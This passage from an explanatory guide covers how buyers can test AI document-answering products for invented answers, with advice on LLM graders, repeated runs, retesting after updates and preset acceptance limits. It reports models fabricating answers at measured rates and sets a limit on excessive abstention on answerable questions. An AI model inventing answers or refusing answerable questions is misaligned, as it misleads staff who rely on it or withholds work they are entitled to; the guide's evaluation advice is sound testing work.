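or 4.3%. Nearly half of its flags will be false alarms, although it agrees with people on 97.5% of the replies. To measure both errors, the buyer needs enough examples of each kind. A random sample of 100 replies would contain about three fabrications, so it makes sense to add 50 or so known fabrications, taken from weaker products or written by hand.

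Published results give little reason to trust a grader without this check. Roig cites research that identified 12 biases in models used as judges, and a study in which a popular set of automatic measures for retrieval systems correlated at only 0.55 with human ratings. The grader should see the source document and the agreed answer but not the product's name. A grader from a different developer than the model being graded is also safer, given the pattern in the Harvey LAB-AA results.

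People should review every reply the grader flags, plus a random sample of those it passes. Reviewers will disagree about some replies. Vals AI had at least two people score each reply, averaged their scores, and sent every zero to a third person.

### Repeat the test, and run it again after every update

A product can answer the same question differently each time. If it invents an answer to a particular question one time in 20, a single test run will probably miss the problem, but if 20 employees each ask that question, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets an invented answer. Three runs of the full question set is a reasonable minimum. The buyer should record the average rate of invented answers and how many questions got one in at least one run.

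Repeated runs don't replace a larger set of questions. Asking 100 questions three times shows how consistently the product answers them, but it gives much less information about other questions than asking 300 different ones.

Some variation between runs has no identifiable cause. In Roig's study, Qwen3 235B fabricated answers 24.0% of the time on one server and 21.6% on another of the same type. A two-point change after an update may therefore have nothing to do with the update.

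Larger changes can come from software other than the model. DeepSeek V3.1 had a fabrication rate of 14.4% on one company's hardware and 6.4% to 8.4% on another's, at the same document length. Roig suspects that the servers ran different versions of the software that operates the model, a difference buyers could not see from the model's name.

The contract should require the vendor to announce changes to the model, the prompt, the search system and the file converter, so that the buyer can rerun the test after each change and compare the replies question by question with the earlier ones. Some vendors will make changes without notice, so it is also worth running 50 questions every month, which takes little effort but will catch only large changes. Keeping some questions unused also helps, because a vendor that has seen the questions its product failed may fix those and little else.

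### Set the limits before seeing the results

Writing the limits down before choosing a favourite prevents a buyer from explaining away a disappointing result. The illustrative limits in this table assume 300 answerable questions, 300 without a straightforward answer, and an error penalty of nine.

| Measure | Illustrative limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers to answerable questions | At least 270 of 300 | The product must be useful |
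| Abstentions on answerable questions | No more than 24 of 300 | Catches excessive caution |
| Wrong answers to answerable questions | No more than 6 of 300 | Catches misreading |
| Invented answers to the other questions | No more than 3 of 300 | Keeps the top of the 95% interval below 3% |
| Replies that describe a missing or blank file | None of the 60 included above | Nothing in such a reply can be relied on |
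| Citations that support the claim | At least 196 of 200 | Staff will rely on them |
| Errors that carry a hedge or a low score | At least half | Lets staff check selectively |
| Rerun after an update | All limits still met | The product may have changed |

If 10% of real questions have no answer, a product that barely met these limits would give 81 right answers and about 2 wrong ones per 100 questions. It would score about 64 if each right answer added one point and each wrong answer subtracted nine. The lawyer can compare that with her colleagues' score on the same questions, then tighten or relax the limits. A product that fails on one measure might still suit a narrower job, such as finding clauses for a lawyer to read.

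Buyers can write limits like these into the contract as conditions of acceptance. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, already requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the truth-seeking principle, a model must acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The questions about absent details and conflicting documents test for much the same behavior.

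In December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies to put the principles into their contracts. Its guidance relies mainly on information from vendors, such as model documentation and acceptable-use policies, and on a way for users to report problems. Neither document sets a maximum fabrication rate or includes a test of whether a model acknowledges uncertainty. To enforce the requirement, an agency would have to write its own test questions and decide how many invented answers to accept.
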